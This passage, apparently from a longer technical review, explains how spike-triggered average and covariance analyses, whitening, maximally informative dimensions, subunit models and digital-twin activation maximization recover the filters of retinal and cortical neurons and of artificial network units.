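- The first-order entry for x₁ is E[x₁²]E[x₂]E[x₃] = 1 · 0 · 0 = 0, and likewise for x₂ and x₃.
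- The second-order entry for the pair x₁ and x₂ is E[x₁²]E[x₂²]E[x₃] = 1 · 1 · 0 = 0. Every other pair also leaves at least one component with an odd power, which averages to zero.
- The third-order entry for x₁, x₂ and x₃ is E[x₁²]E[x₂²]E[x₃²] = 1.

The unit depends on three directions, but the signal in both the STA and the STC is exactly zero, so collecting more data would not help either method find them. A second-order Wiener series predicts zero for every input, while a third-order series describes the unit perfectly.

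Hong and colleagues state the general condition that the STC reveals all the relevant directions unless the average Hessian, adjusted for the STA, has null directions, along which it is zero. For the product of three inputs, every direction is null. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a nonlinearity can leave both the mean and the variance of the spike-triggering stimuli unchanged. This is one reason they treat the number of recovered filters as a lower bound. They add that most known nonlinearities in neurons change the mean, the variance or both.

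Small changes to the unit often remove the blind spot. If a rectifier follows the product, the unit becomes max(0, x₁x₂x₃), and the STC gives a variance of 2 along x₁, x₂ and x₃ and 1 along every other direction. For the original unit, the researcher can get the same effect by weighting each input by the absolute value of the activation. With 784 pixels, about a million noise images would then be enough to recover each direction to within 5 degrees.

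This remedy does not always work. For example, suppose a unit outputs 1 if x₁x₂x₃ is positive, which happens when an even number of the three inputs are negative, and 0 otherwise. Its activation is never negative, so ignoring the sign changes nothing, and half of all input vectors activate it, so there is plenty of data. Its STA is still zero, and its STC still has a variance of 1 in every direction.

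Activation maximization does better on the plain product. Among inputs of length c, the activation has four peaks, at c/√3 times (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). A single search finds only one peak, so the unit appears to have one filter. Any three peaks span the relevant subspace, and searches started from random images would find three different peaks after four or five attempts on average.

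### Sparse and conjunctive units in networks

A conjunctive unit responds only when several features are present together. The simplest way to build one in a rectifier network is with a threshold. If each of k features is either 0 or 1, the unit max(0, x₁ + … + x_k − (k − 1)) is active only when all of them are 1. Under Gaussian noise, this unit has a single filter and a threshold of (k − 1)/√k standard deviations, which is 1.15 for three features and about 3 for eleven. Low-order kernels describe such a unit poorly, but the STA can still recover its filter given enough inputs.

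Networks with bilinear layers can compute true products. One layer can compute x₁x₂, and a later layer that receives this value along with x₃ can output x₁x₂x₃. Pearce and colleagues read the quadratic form of a single layer from its weights. Their method would describe each step exactly, but it would not describe x₁x₂x₃ as a function of the original input.

For a sparse unit, the threshold calculation roughly estimates how many noise images are needed to characterize it. If the weighted sum behind a feature has a Gaussian distribution, a feature that is active on one input in a thousand has a threshold of 3.1 standard deviations. The switch-like neurons that Balogh proposed in GPT-2 may also belong in this group. However, a unit that rarely activates on noise may activate often on real inputs, or the reverse, so its activity on the training data does not reliably predict the number of noise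 images needed.

### Thresholds in model neurons and in the retina

Simulations of spiking neurons confirm that a high threshold does not change the directions that covariance analysis finds. Fairhall, Burlingame and colleagues (2006), in *Selectivity for Multiple Stimulus Features in Retinal Ganglion Cells*, simulated a neuron that fires when its filtered input rises past a threshold. Covariance analysis found two directions, one essentially the filter and the other the filter's rate of change over time. The rate of change matters because the filtered input has to be rising when the neuron fires. Both directions stayed the same for thresholds of 1.5, 2 and 2.5. Each analysis used 30,000 spikes, so the comparison does not account for the longer recording needed to collect that many spikes at a high threshold.

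Fairhall and colleagues then recorded from 59 ganglion cells in salamander retinas during random flicker. They found two to six significant directions per cell, and models built on these directions accounted for 80% to 100% of the information in the cells' spikes. Some responses were far from linear. Seven cells fired both when the light brightened and when it dimmed, and their spike-triggering stimuli formed two separate clusters.

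Subspace methods fail in a different way when a neuron's response depends on its own recent spikes, as in the simulation by Simoncelli and colleagues. An integrate-and-fire neuron adds up its input until it reaches a threshold, then fires and resets. The Hodgkin–Huxley model describes in more detail how ion channels produce a spike. Schwartz and colleagues report that several groups got biased estimates and artifactual filters from simulations of these two models. For example, a neuron cannot fire again immediately after a spike, and the analysis may represent this pause as a suppressive filter acting on the stimulus.

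These filters can still carry information about the cell. Mato and Samengo (2008), in *Type I and type II neuron models are selectively driven by differential stimulus features*, used covariance analysis to compare the Hodgkin–Huxley model, whose firing rate jumps to a finite value as input current increases, with a model that can start firing at an arbitrarily low rate. Currents that push the voltage up were enough to drive the second model, while the Hodgkin–Huxley neuron responded best to currents that push it both down and up, near the cell's own frequency. The directions were systematic, even though they reflected both the spike mechanism and any filter. In an artificial network, this problem could affect recurrent units, whose activation depends on their own earlier values.

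In *Divisive suppression explains high-precision firing and contrast adaptation in retinal ganglion cells*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2016) compare a free nonlinearity with a model of a known circuit in the mouse retina. They recorded the excitatory current entering 13 ganglion cells while a spot of light flickered. They modeled the current as an excitatory signal multiplied by a suppression factor, each with its own filter and nonlinear function. The factor falls below 1 when the stimulus resembles the suppressive filter or its negative. Schwartz and colleagues point out that a second-order Wiener series cannot express this kind of division.

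The alternative used two covariance filters and an unrestricted function of their outputs. It performed nearly as well as the divisive model, though the difference was significant. The divisive model's filters lay almost entirely in the plane of the covariance filters, so the covariance analysis had found the right subspace. But the nonlinearity over the covariance filters was not a product of two simple functions, whereas the divisive model's was. The eigenvectors therefore gave good predictions but did not separate excitation from suppression. Cui and colleagues had too few spikes to compare the models' predictions of the cells' output in the same way.

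### Moving the noise to where the unit responds

One remedy for a network unit is to center the noise on an input x₀ that activates the unit, rather than on a blank image. A researcher adds Gaussian noise to x₀ and averages the product of the noise and the unit's activation. By Stein's lemma, the result is the unit's average gradient in the neighborhood of x₀.

Suppose x₀ lies at the threshold of the threshold-3 unit, so that w·x₀ = 3. Half of the noisy inputs then activate the unit, and the calculation is the same as for a threshold of zero. A million inputs give an error of about 2 degrees instead of 16, and a quadratic again explains nearly all of the variance. For the product of three inputs, noise centered on (1, 1, 1) gives an average gradient of (1, 1, 1). The average Hessian has eigenvalues of 2, −1 and −1, so all three directions become detectable.

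Researchers can find x₀ with activation maximization or use a photograph that strongly activates the unit. The resulting description is only local. For example, the quadratic fitted around the threshold gives 0.49 for a typical input from the original noise, with z near 0, even though the unit is silent there. If a unit has several separate active regions, like the retinal cells that respond to both brightening and dimming, the researcher needs a center in each.

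### The cost of higher-order statistics

The remaining option is to measure the higher orders. Under Gaussian noise, each estimated coefficient adds about 1/n of the unit's variance to the prediction error, where n is the number of inputs. A third-order kernel for 784 pixels has 81 million distinct coefficients, so keeping the added error to 10% of the variance takes about 800 million inputs, compared with 3 million for a second-order kernel.

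Franz and Schölkopf reduce the computation by fitting the polynomial with regression instead of measuring each coefficient by cross-correlation. Because (x·x′)ⁿ already contains every product of n components, their method doesn't have to list them. It solves a system with one unknown per recorded input instead of one per coefficient, and the inputs don't have to be Gaussian. However, the data still have to determine the same number of coefficients. With fewer inputs than coefficients, many polynomials fit the data equally well, and the method returns one with small coefficients, which may not be the polynomial the unit computes.

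Another approach, which Paninski compared with the STA, leaves N free and searches for the direction whose filter output best predicts the response. For the product of three inputs, the best single direction is (1, 1, 1)/√3, which explains 22% of the variance. The search would have trouble finding it, because a random direction in 784 dimensions explains only about a hundred-millionth of the variance, far too little to guide the search. The unit's gradient avoids this problem because it lies in the relevant subspace at every input. At (1, 2, 3), for example, the gradient is (6, 3, 2). Methods that combine gradients from many inputs can recover all three directions.

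## Natural images as stimuli

An image classifier learns from photographs, so a description of its units should hold for photographs. The spike-triggered average (STA) and spike-triggered covariance (STC) can be computed with photographs instead of noise, but the proofs that these statistics find the relevant subspace rely on symmetries that photographs lack. Neighboring pixels tend to have similar values, and edges create further structure that correlations between pairs of pixels do not capture.

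### Why the average needs symmetric stimuli

The proof that the spike-triggered average (STA) finds a unit's filter assumes that the stimuli are spherically symmetric, meaning that all stimuli of the same length are equally likely. The proof uses this symmetry to pair each stimulus with an equally likely mirror image on the other side of the filter.

A unit with two inputs shows what can go wrong otherwise. It outputs 1 if w·x exceeds 0.7 and 0 otherwise, where w = (0.8, 0.6). The experimenter shows four stimuli equally often:

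| Stimulus | w·x | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.8 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | −0.8 | 0 |
| (0, −1) | −0.6 | 0 |

Only the first stimulus activates the unit, so the STA is (1, 0), which is 37 degrees from w. Collecting more data does not help, because every trial uses one of the same four stimuli. The experiment lacks the mirror image of (1, 0) across w, which is (0.28, 0.96). This stimulus also has a length of 1 and a w·x of 0.8, so it would activate the unit. The average of the two is (0.64, 0.48), which points along w.

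The size of the bias depends on the nonlinearity. With a threshold of 0.5, both (1, 0) and (0, 1) activate the unit, and the STA is 8 degrees away from w. If the unit instead outputs max(0, w·x), the two stimuli get weights of 0.8 and 0.6, and the STA points exactly along w. Schwartz and colleagues note that linear and half-rectified neurons avoid the bias in this way. An experimenter who does not know the nonlinearity cannot tell how large the bias is.

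Schwartz and colleagues simulated a similar case with ten stimulus dimensions and a neuron whose response follows an S-shaped curve. Each stimulus had one component of 1 or −1 and nine zeros, and the STA was strongly biased toward one of the axes. When they instead drew every component from a uniform distribution, the STA was biased toward a corner of the stimulus space.

### False filters from binary noise

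The usual form of STC compares the variance of the spike-triggering stimuli with that of all stimuli, and it has a stricter requirement. The comparison is reliable for Gaussian noise because the noise's components along perpendicular directions are independent. In other distributions, selecting stimuli by their component along one direction can change their variance along another, even if the unit ignores the second direction.

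Binary noise, in which every pixel is either 1 or −1, has this problem. The threshold unit from the first section has the filter (0.6, 0.8, 0) and is active only when the filter output exceeds 0.9. With binary pixels, the output can only be 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 or −1.4, so the unit is active only if the first two pixels are both 1. Because neither pixel varies among the stimuli that activate the unit, STC gives a variance of 0 for every direction in the plane of these two pixels. This includes (0.8, −0.6, 0), which has no effect on the unit, so the unit appears to have two filters instead of one.

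Schwartz and colleagues found the same kind of error in a larger simulation. They repeated their test of the divisive normalization neuron, which has one driving filter and two suppressive ones, using binary instead of Gaussian stimuli. Four eigenvalues were now significantly low. Two belonged to the real suppressive filters, and the other two were artifacts, each with a few very strong pixels. The artifacts arose because binary stimuli with a large component along the STA vary less in some directions, and most stimuli that trigger spikes are of this kind.

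Their partial cure is conditional whitening:

1. Sort the stimuli into slices by their component along the STA.
2. Compute the covariance of the stimuli in each slice.
3. Rescale each slice so that its variance is the same in all directions perpendicular to the STA.
4. Recombine the slices and compute the STC again.

Only the two real suppressive filters remained significant. The rescaling equalizes the variances but does not make the stimuli Gaussian, and Schwartz and colleagues warn that no general remedy exists. They recommend simulating a single-filter neuron's responses to the stimuli from the experiment. Any significant STC filter in that simulation must be an artifact.

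Experimenters use binary noise despite this risk because it is easy to generate and its high contrast evokes more spikes. They often justify it by assuming that the filter changes little from one pixel to the next. The filter output is then a sum of many pixels with similar weights, so its distribution is close to Gaussian.

### Symmetry without Gaussian stimuli

Samengo and Gollisch show that STC can work with non-Gaussian stimuli if the experimenter interprets the eigenvalues differently. When the stimulus distribution is spherically symmetric, the irrelevant directions share one eigenvalue, but it need not equal the stimulus variance. The experimenter should therefore look for eigenvalues that differ from the large group of equal ones.

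They demonstrated this on a simulated neuron with two filters and 20-dimensional stimuli. All the stimuli had the same length, and their variance was 1 in every direction. The neuron fired mainly when at least one filter output was far from zero. Because the length was fixed, a stimulus with large components along the filters had small components elsewhere, so the eigenvalues for the irrelevant directions clustered around 0.8. Since the variances must add up to 20, the two relevant directions had variances of about 2.8. An experimenter who compared every eigenvalue with 1 would have mistaken all 18 irrelevant directions for suppressive ones.

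Results from fixed-length stimuli can still be ambiguous. If x₁² + x₂² + x₃² = 1, the energy unit's activation, x₁² + x₂², equals 1 − x₃², so no experiment with these stimuli can show whether the unit depends on x₁ and x₂ or on x₃. STC would give two equal eigenvalues and one outlier, and the outlier would correspond to x₃, the only input the unit ignores. With hundreds of dimensions, the experimenter can usually resolve the ambiguity by assuming that only a few directions matter. Otherwise, the experimenter needs stimuli from a second distribution, such as images of several lengths.

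Stimuli whose distribution is spherical but not Gaussian suit experiments that present separate images, for example to give every image the same contrast. A continuous stream, in which each new value is part of many overlapping stimuli, cannot produce such a distribution.

### What whitening removes

The symmetry argument also covers elliptic distributions, which become spherical after stretching or compressing the stimulus space along perpendicular axes. This rescaling is called whitening. Correlated Gaussian noise is one example. If C₀ is the covariance matrix of all the stimuli, the corrected estimate of a single filter is

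k ∝ C₀⁻¹a,

where a is the STA. For several filters, the experimenter uses the eigenvectors of C₀⁻¹C, where C is the STC matrix.

If a unit depends only on the first of two neighboring pixels, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.9 between them, its STA under Gaussian stimuli points along (1, 0.9). This is 42 degrees from the true filter, (1, 0), because the second pixel is usually bright when the first is. Multiplying the STA by C₀⁻¹ recovers the true filter.

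An older version of STC subtracts C₀ from C instead of dividing C by C₀. The two agree for Gaussian stimuli. Samengo and Gollisch compared them on stimuli from the surface of a 20-dimensional ellipsoid, with a variance of 16 in two directions and 1 in the others. For a neuron with two filters, division gave two outlying eigenvalues and the correct subspace, while subtraction gave four outliers, two of them spurious.

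Whitening also amplifies sampling error. In the two-pixel example, the variance is 1.9 along the direction of the pixels' sum and 0.1 along the direction of their difference. Dividing by the variance leaves an error along the difference that is about 4.4 times the error along the sum. The variances in photographs are much more uneven. The variance of a pattern falls roughly with the square of its spatial frequency, so a pattern ten times finer has a hundredth of the variance and ten times the error after whitening.

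The usual remedy is to drop the directions in which the stimuli barely vary, for example those with variance below 5% of the largest. In one simulation with correlated Gaussian stimuli, Samengo and Gollisch dropped 11 of 20 dimensions. The estimate then cannot show whether the unit responds to any of the dropped directions.

### What whitening leaves behind

Whitened photographs still contain edges. An edge appears where patterns of many spatial frequencies line up, and whitening changes the strength of these patterns but not their alignment. Whitening therefore makes the pixels uncorrelated but not independent, and their joint distribution is neither Gaussian nor spherical.

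Sharpee, Rust and Bialek (2004), in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, derived the resulting error for stimuli that are nearly Gaussian. They multiplied a Gaussian density by exp(εH(x)), where H describes the departure from the Gaussian shape and ε is a small number. For a unit with one filter, the whitened average is then

C₀⁻¹E[f(x)x] = αk + ε E[(f(x) − c k·x)∇H(x)].

Here α is a constant, c is the average slope of the response along the filter, and the average on the right is over the Gaussian distribution. The first term is the correct answer, and the second is an error that can point in any direction and does not shrink with more data. The error vanishes if the response is a straight line, or if ε is zero, because the stimuli are then Gaussian. The most nonlinear units therefore have the largest errors.

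Sharpee and colleagues measured the effect by simulating a neuron with one filter and a noisy threshold, using 30-by-30-pixel patches of photographs as stimuli. They weighted each patch by the neuron's exact firing probability, which removed the randomness of the spikes. The whitened STA had an overlap of only 0.14 with the true filter (1 is a perfect match and 0 is perpendicular), which corresponds to an angle of about 82 degrees. In a separate comparison, whitening recovered a model neuron's filter when the stimuli were Gaussian noise with the covariance of photographs, but gave a distorted filter when the stimuli were the photographs themselves, so the correlations alone did not cause the distortion.

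### Strong correlations can hide real directions

Gaussian noise with the same pairwise correlations as photographs avoids the error caused by higher-order structure, and in theory STC works with it. Aljadeff, Segev and colleagues (2013) found in *Spike Triggered Covariance in Strongly Correlated Gaussian Stimuli* that in practice STC can miss relevant directions unless the recording is very long.

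The problem comes from a single direction, the coherent mode, along which all the pixels become brighter or darker together. This mode arises because the correlation between two pixels in a small patch is positive and depends only weakly on the distance between them. In one set of 16-by-16-pixel patches, the variance along this mode was about 100 times that along an average direction.

An estimated variance has a random error proportional to the variance itself. For one of their simulated neurons, Aljadeff and colleagues used 1,189 stimuli and 329 spikes. By their formula, chance alone would change the measured variance along the coherent mode by about nine times the variance along an average direction. A suppressive filter can at most reduce the variance along its direction to zero, which is a much smaller change. The standard significance test shuffles the spikes and records the most extreme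 eigenvalues, so the coherent mode determines how large a change must be to count as significant. The test found no significant direction for this neuron, although the variance along its true filter was far lower than random spikes could produce.

Whitening the stimuli first did not help, because the experimenter has to estimate the variances from the same limited data. Some directions with intermediate variance are so poorly estimated that rescaling them adds new errors.

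The correction removes the coherent mode from every stimulus and tests for significance in the remaining directions. It then matches each significant direction to an eigenvector of the full analysis to recover that direction's component along the coherent mode. In simulations, the corrected method needed about a tenth as many spikes to find the full relevant subspace. At the same firing rate, it also needed fewer spikes with correlated noise than ordinary STC did with white noise.

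Aljadeff and colleagues then analyzed 22 ganglion cells from salamander retinas stimulated with noise that had the covariance of natural images. Without the correction, a third of the cells had no significant directions. The correction raised the average from 1.1 directions per cell to 4.6 and increased the number in 21 of the 22 cells. One cell went from one direction to six, and the new directions contained small spots that may correspond to subunits of its receptive field. Nobody knows the true number of directions for these cells, so the evidence that the added ones are real comes mainly from the simulations, where the correction recovered the model's filters.

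### Maximally informative dimensions

Sharpee and colleagues proposed a method that needs no symmetry at all. It searches for the direction whose filter output carries the most information about whether the neuron fires, and it works as follows:

1. Choose a trial direction v, such as one of the stimuli.
2. Compute the filter output u = v·x for every stimulus.
3. Make one histogram of u for all the stimuli, P(u), and another for those that triggered a spike, P(u | spike).
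4. Compute the information I(v) = Σ P(u | spike) log₂[P(u | spike) / P(u)], summed over the bins.
5. Change v to increase I(v), and repeat from step 2.

The method compares a histogram of filter outputs for the stimuli that triggered spikes with one for all the stimuli shown, whatever their distribution. Correlations and edges in the photographs affect both histograms. A filter's output cannot carry more information about a spike than the whole stimulus does, and for a neuron with one filter, the true filter's output reaches this limit.

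The experimenter can measure this limit, the total information, without knowing any filters. For a neuron, the experimenter repeats the same stimuli many times to estimate the firing rate for each. For a network unit whose activations are never negative, one pass over the images is enough, because the total information is the average of (f/f̄)log₂(f/f̄), where f̄ is the mean activation. If the best single direction captures less than the total information, the experimenter searches for two directions together, then three, and so on.

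The method found a filter from about 50,000 spikes on the photographs where the whitened STA had failed. Its overlap with the true filter was 0.92, an angle of 23 degrees instead of 82. For a model complex cell with two filters, the best single direction captured about 60% of the information. Two directions captured about 90%, the same as the true filters to within the noise, and the overlap between the estimated and true planes was 0.82. A third simulation played English or Russian prose to a model auditory neuron. The STA differed between the two languages, but the most informative direction was almost the same for both and matched the true filter.

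Maximizing I(v) is harder than computing the STA or STC. The STA is a single average and STC a single eigenvalue problem, but I(v) can have several local maxima, so a search that only climbs may stop at one that isn't the highest. Sharpee and colleagues used simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a step that lowers the information, but does so less often as the search continues. Searching for two directions took much longer than searching for one. By 2006, researchers had applied the method only to one or two directions at a time.

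Searching for too few directions can also cause errors when stimuli are correlated. An irrelevant direction can partly substitute for a relevant one that the search left out, so the best single direction for a two-filter neuron may lie outside the relevant subspace. The experimenter should therefore compare the information the filter captures with the total information before interpreting it.

No method can identify the right direction if the stimuli don't determine it. With the four stimuli in the first example, one spike carries 2 bits of information because it identifies one stimulus out of four. Both w and (1, 0) capture both bits, as does almost every direction between them. The search would not single out w, but the tie would at least show that the data are insufficient, whereas the STA gives one wrong answer.

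### Noise and photographs in visual cortex

In 2005, Touryan, Felsen and Dan compared natural images with white noise as stimuli for neurons in the primary visual cortex. According to Schwartz and colleagues, the researchers whitened the natural images and then applied STC. For complex cells, the first two eigenvectors were similar to those from white noise. STC needed far fewer natural images than white-noise stimuli to get this result, probably because the natural images made the cells fire more.

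The analysis of natural images also produced significant filters that the white noise analysis did not. Touryan and colleagues found similar extra filters when they simulated neurons responding to natural images, and concluded that they were artifacts. For these cells, whitening was evidently enough to recover the strongest directions, though no theorem guarantees this, but not to determine how many directions there were. Without the simulation and the comparison with white noise, the researchers could have mistaken the artifacts for real features.

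Even when noise and natural images yield the same filters, a model fitted to noise may not predict responses to photographs. Felsen, Touryan and colleagues (2005), in *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes*, identified each neuron's features from its responses to natural images, then measured its sensitivity to those features in natural images and in random stimuli. Complex cells were markedly more sensitive in natural images, but simple cells were not. The difference came from how the phases of spatial frequencies align in natural images, not from the frequencies' amplitudes, so Gaussian noise with the spectrum of photographs would not have revealed it. A model with the right two filters and a nonlinearity estimated from noise would underestimate how strongly complex cells respond to their features in a photograph.

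### The case for designed stimuli and the case for natural ones

In 2005, two essays drew opposite conclusions from such results. Rust and Movshon, in *In praise of artifice*, argued that researchers should build models with artificial stimuli and test them on natural scenes. Felsen and Dan, in *A natural approach to studying vision*, argued that natural stimuli are vital for understanding what sensory neurons do. Both sides wanted models that predict responses to natural scenes.

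The argument for designed stimuli is that they give the experimenter control. With Gaussian noise, the experimenter knows in advance which errors can arise in the analysis, whereas with photographs the errors depend on the neuron's nonlinearity, which the experiment is supposed to measure. Two features, such as a dog's ear and head, may also appear together in every photograph, and then only a designed image can separate them. It also helps to use natural scenes only for testing, because a model that passes has then predicted responses to a kind of stimulus that was not used to build it.

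Supporters of natural stimuli can reply that control is of little use if the experiment never evokes the behavior that matters. White noise barely drives many neurons in higher visual areas, and neurons that do respond to it may behave differently than they do under natural stimuli, as the complex cells did. Schwartz and colleagues also mention that neurons in the relay between the retina and the cortex fire bursts of spikes more often under natural stimulation than under white noise. Neurons also adapt to the stimuli they receive, so a long run of noise may change the response function being measured. Finally, experimenters can design stimuli only around features that someone has already thought of.

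Part of this dispute does not apply to artificial networks. A network with fixed weights does not adapt to noise, so noise and photographs sample the same response function. However, some units may barely respond to noise.

If the linear-nonlinear model holds for both kinds of input, the relevant subspace is a property of the unit, and a sound method should find the same subspace with any stimuli that cover the space. Wiener kernels, by contrast, can change with the stimuli even when they are estimated correctly. If two estimates of the subspace disagree, either one of the methods has produced an artifact or the unit does not follow a model with so few filters. Simulating a unit with known filters on the same photographs helps distinguish these explanations.

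## Visual cortex under three methods

In the classical account of the primary visual cortex (V1), a simple cell has one filter and a complex cell has two. Since 2002, neuroscientists have tested this account using covariance analysis, models that repeat one filter at many positions, and digital twins. A digital twin is a network fitted to recorded responses and then probed in place of the neurons. Researchers have also built digital twins for V4, a middle stage of the visual cortex where neurons respond to textures, shapes and colors.

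### More filters than the classical models

In 2002, Touryan, Lau and Dan applied STC to complex cells in cats and recovered pairs of orthogonal, oriented filters, much as the classical account predicts. Rust and colleagues then analyzed macaque V1 and found larger sets of filters. Each frame of their stimulus was a row of 16 bars at the neuron's preferred orientation, each randomly black or white. Vintch, Movshon and Simoncelli (2015) report in *A Convolutional Subunit Model for Neuronal Responses in Macaque V1* that studies of this kind have found from one to more than a dozen filters per V1 neuron.

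Some of these counts may be too high because binary bars can produce false filters, and some may be too low because recording more spikes can reveal more filters.

Many of the additional filters suppress the neuron, whereas the classical simple and complex cells have no suppressive filters. To predict the firing rate, Rust and colleagues combined the filter outputs into an excitatory signal E and a suppressive signal S. E adds the half-squared output of the STA to weighted squares of the excitatory STC outputs. S is a weighted sum of the squared suppressive outputs. The firing rate is then

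α + (βE^ρ − δS^ρ) / (γE^ρ + εS^ρ + 1),

with six constants fitted to each neuron. Suppression can therefore both subtract from the response and divide it.

This model applies to both simple and complex cells, but its filters are hard to interpret as parts of a neuron. STC makes the filters perpendicular to one another, and Vintch and colleagues note that those after the first pair spread out over space and time in a way that real cells generally do not.

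### One filter at many positions

In 1962, Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell adds up the responses of many simple cells that prefer the same orientation at slightly different positions. Vintch and colleagues built this idea into a model made of subunits. Each subunit is a small LN unit that receives one patch of the stimulus, and all the subunits share a filter k and a nonlinear function N:

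g(x) = Σ wₛ N(k·xₛ)

Here xₛ is the patch at position s, and wₛ is the weight of that position. A convolutional image network also applies the same filter at every position. The full model has one such sum for excitation and another for suppression, each with its own filter. It combines the two sums, then applies a rectifying function to get the firing rate.

A toy unit shows why STC does not reveal a shared filter. The unit receives four pixels in a row and compares each pair of neighbors:

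f(x) = (x₁ − x₂)² + (x₂ − x₃)² + (x₃ − x₄)²

Its only filter, (1, −1), appears at three positions. Under standard Gaussian noise, STC gives the following relevant directions:

| Direction | Variance |
|---|---|
| (0.27, −0.65, 0.65, −0.27) | 2.14 |
| (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | 1.67 |
| (0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65) | 1.20 |

These directions span the correct subspace, but each one covers all four pixels, and none looks like a comparison of two neighboring pixels. Among inputs of a fixed length, activation maximization returns the direction in the first row or its negative, so it does not reveal the filter either.

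However, the covariance matrix still contains the filter. For subunits that square their filter outputs, the average Hessian is

E[∇²f] = 2 Σ wₛ kₛkₛᵀ,

where kₛ is the filter shifted to position s. The whole matrix therefore depends on one short filter and a list of weights, and a researcher can search for the filter and weights that best reproduce it. In the toy unit, only the first copy of the filter involves x₁. The first row of the matrix is (2, −2, 0, 0), which is proportional to that copy. Wu, Park and Pillow developed this link between STC and subunit models in 2015 under the name convolutional STC.

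Vintch and colleagues use the same name for a simpler procedure that supplies starting values for their fit. They cut each stimulus into overlapping blocks the size of the filter and compute one covariance matrix from all the blocks. The eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues are the first guesses for the excitatory and suppressive filters. For the toy unit, the variance is 1.89 along (1, −1) and 1.22 along (1, 1), so the first guess is already the true filter. Vintch and colleagues then fit the whole model directly to the spikes, because errors in an estimated covariance matrix would carry over into any filter derived from it.

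### How well the subunit model predicts V1

Vintch and colleagues compared four models on two sets of macaque neurons, 52 from the experiments with flickering bars and 38 new ones stimulated with a 16-by-16 grid of random pixels. The energy model is the classical complex cell with a similar suppressive pair of filters subtracted. The table gives the average correlation between the predicted firing rate and the spike count on data not used for fitting.

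| Model | Random bars | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| LN with one filter | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Energy | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| STC-based | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Subunit | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The correlations are low partly because spikes are noisy. For 21 neurons, the researchers repeated one pixel sequence 20 times and predicted each response from the average of the other 19. The subunit model did 76% as well as this average, compared with 49% for the STC-based model.

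The STC-based model fitted the training data better than the subunit model, but it kept only 67% of its performance on new data from the bar experiments, while the subunit model kept 96%. The STC-based model generalized less well because fitting it requires estimating many more quantities. With 16 bars over 16 frames, the stimulus has 256 dimensions, which gives a covariance matrix with 32,896 distinct entries. The subunit model has two 8-by-8 filters (128 weights in total), plus position weights and nonlinear functions. Vintch and colleagues acknowledge that the more flexible STC-based model could match or outperform the subunit model with enough data.

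They also write that the subunit model outperforms the alternatives for all cells, but their own examples contradict this. The STC-based model has a correlation of 0.56 for their example simple cell and 0.47 for their example complex cell, compared with 0.55 and 0.42 for the subunit model. The subunit model's advantage therefore holds only on average across neurons.

Unlike a list of perpendicular STC filters, the fitted parameters separate the feature a cell prefers from the region where it detects that feature. This clarifies how simple and complex cells are related. The example simple cell applies its filter in a small region and responds to one polarity, while the example complex cell applies its filter over a broad region and responds to both. Across neurons, more complex-like cells have larger regions.

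Vintch and colleagues also tested the models on drifting gratings, which they had not used for fitting. The subunit model predicted the preferred direction and tuning width most accurately, but all four models predicted broader tuning than the neurons had. The researchers had to refit the output nonlinearity because gratings have a higher effective contrast than noise. The filters therefore transferred to the new stimuli better than the full response function did.

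### Searching a twin for the most exciting image

These methods are difficult to use in V4, where neurons prefer features too complex to list in advance. For images of 100 by 100 pixels, the rule of thumb of 100 spikes per dimension implies a million spikes per neuron. Neuroscientists instead use activation maximization. They fit a network to a neuron's responses to photographs, then use the network's gradient to search for the image that most excites the neuron.

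Willeke, Restivo and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, built twins of more than 1,200 macaque neurons, using roughly 9,000 to 12,000 grayscale photographs per recording session. Each twin is an LN model that receives features from an image classifier instead of pixels. The twins share the early and middle layers of the classifier, ResNet-50, with its weights fixed. For each neuron, the researchers fitted a location in the image and a weighted sum of the 1,024 features computed there, followed by a nonlinear function. This takes 1,028 parameters per neuron, about a tenth of the number of pixels.

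The twins' predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the neurons' mean responses to photographs not used for fitting. The most exciting images contained curves, grids, fur-like textures and shapes resembling eyes.

The researchers then tested these images in one of the monkeys. They recorded responses, fitted the twins, and recorded from the same neurons again later that day while showing the monkey the optimized images.

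They chose up to six of the best-predicted neurons per session, 55 in total. For comparison, they showed the seven photographs out of 5,000 that each twin ranked highest, matched to the optimized image in size, position and contrast.

On average, a neuron responded more strongly to its own optimized image than to these photographs or to images optimized for other neurons. The twins predicted responses to the optimized and selected images as accurately as responses to ordinary photographs, with a correlation of 0.61 for both. This is good evidence that the search finds images that drive V4 neurons, though the test covered only the neurons whose responses the twins predicted best.

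A single image per neuron also makes it easy to compare hundreds of neurons. Willeke and colleagues showed 25 people two sets of nine optimized images, one from neurons recorded along the same probe and one from neurons in other sessions. On average, people picked the same-probe set as more consistent in 73% of sessions. This suggests that nearby V4 neurons at different depths often prefer similar features. STC filters would be harder to compare this way because many sets of filters span the same subspace.

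### The least exciting images

Several members of the same team also used twins to find the images that excite a neuron least. They started with recordings of 453 V1 neurons and 394 V4 neurons in macaques. They kept 443 V1 twins and 205 V4 twins whose predictions correlated above 0.4 with the neurons' average responses to new images. They then ranked 1.2 million photographs by each twin's predicted response and ran the gradient search both to increase and to decrease that response.

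About 71% of the V1 neurons and 82% of the V4 neurons gave graded responses to many photographs instead of responding strongly to only a few, though the cutoff between the two groups is arbitrary. The graded neurons tended to fire more than the others while the screen was gray, so their firing had room to fall. The images that excited each graded neuron least shared recognizable features, such as a particular texture or contour. For all 168 graded neurons in V4 and 281 of the 315 in V1, these images resembled one another significantly more than random images did. The researchers call this pattern dual-feature selectivity, because one feature raises the firing rate and another lowers it.

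As a control, they simulated a simple cell and a complex cell with the same striped filter. The simple cell's least exciting images had the preferred orientation with the stripes shifted, while the complex cell's least exciting images had nothing in common. The recorded V1 neurons fit neither pattern, because their least exciting images could also differ from the most exciting ones in orientation, spatial frequency or texture. But the simulated cells had no suppressive filters, and a model with suppressive filters, like those from STC or the subunit fit, could also have structured least exciting images. So for V1, the twins mostly extend an earlier finding to photographs rather than overturn it.

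The animal evidence in this study came from 75 test photographs that the researchers had already shown the animals. For neurons with graded responses, the photograph with the lowest predicted response usually evoked a response below baseline. For the more selective neurons, the twins could not identify the least exciting photograph, because most photographs evoked about the same weak response.

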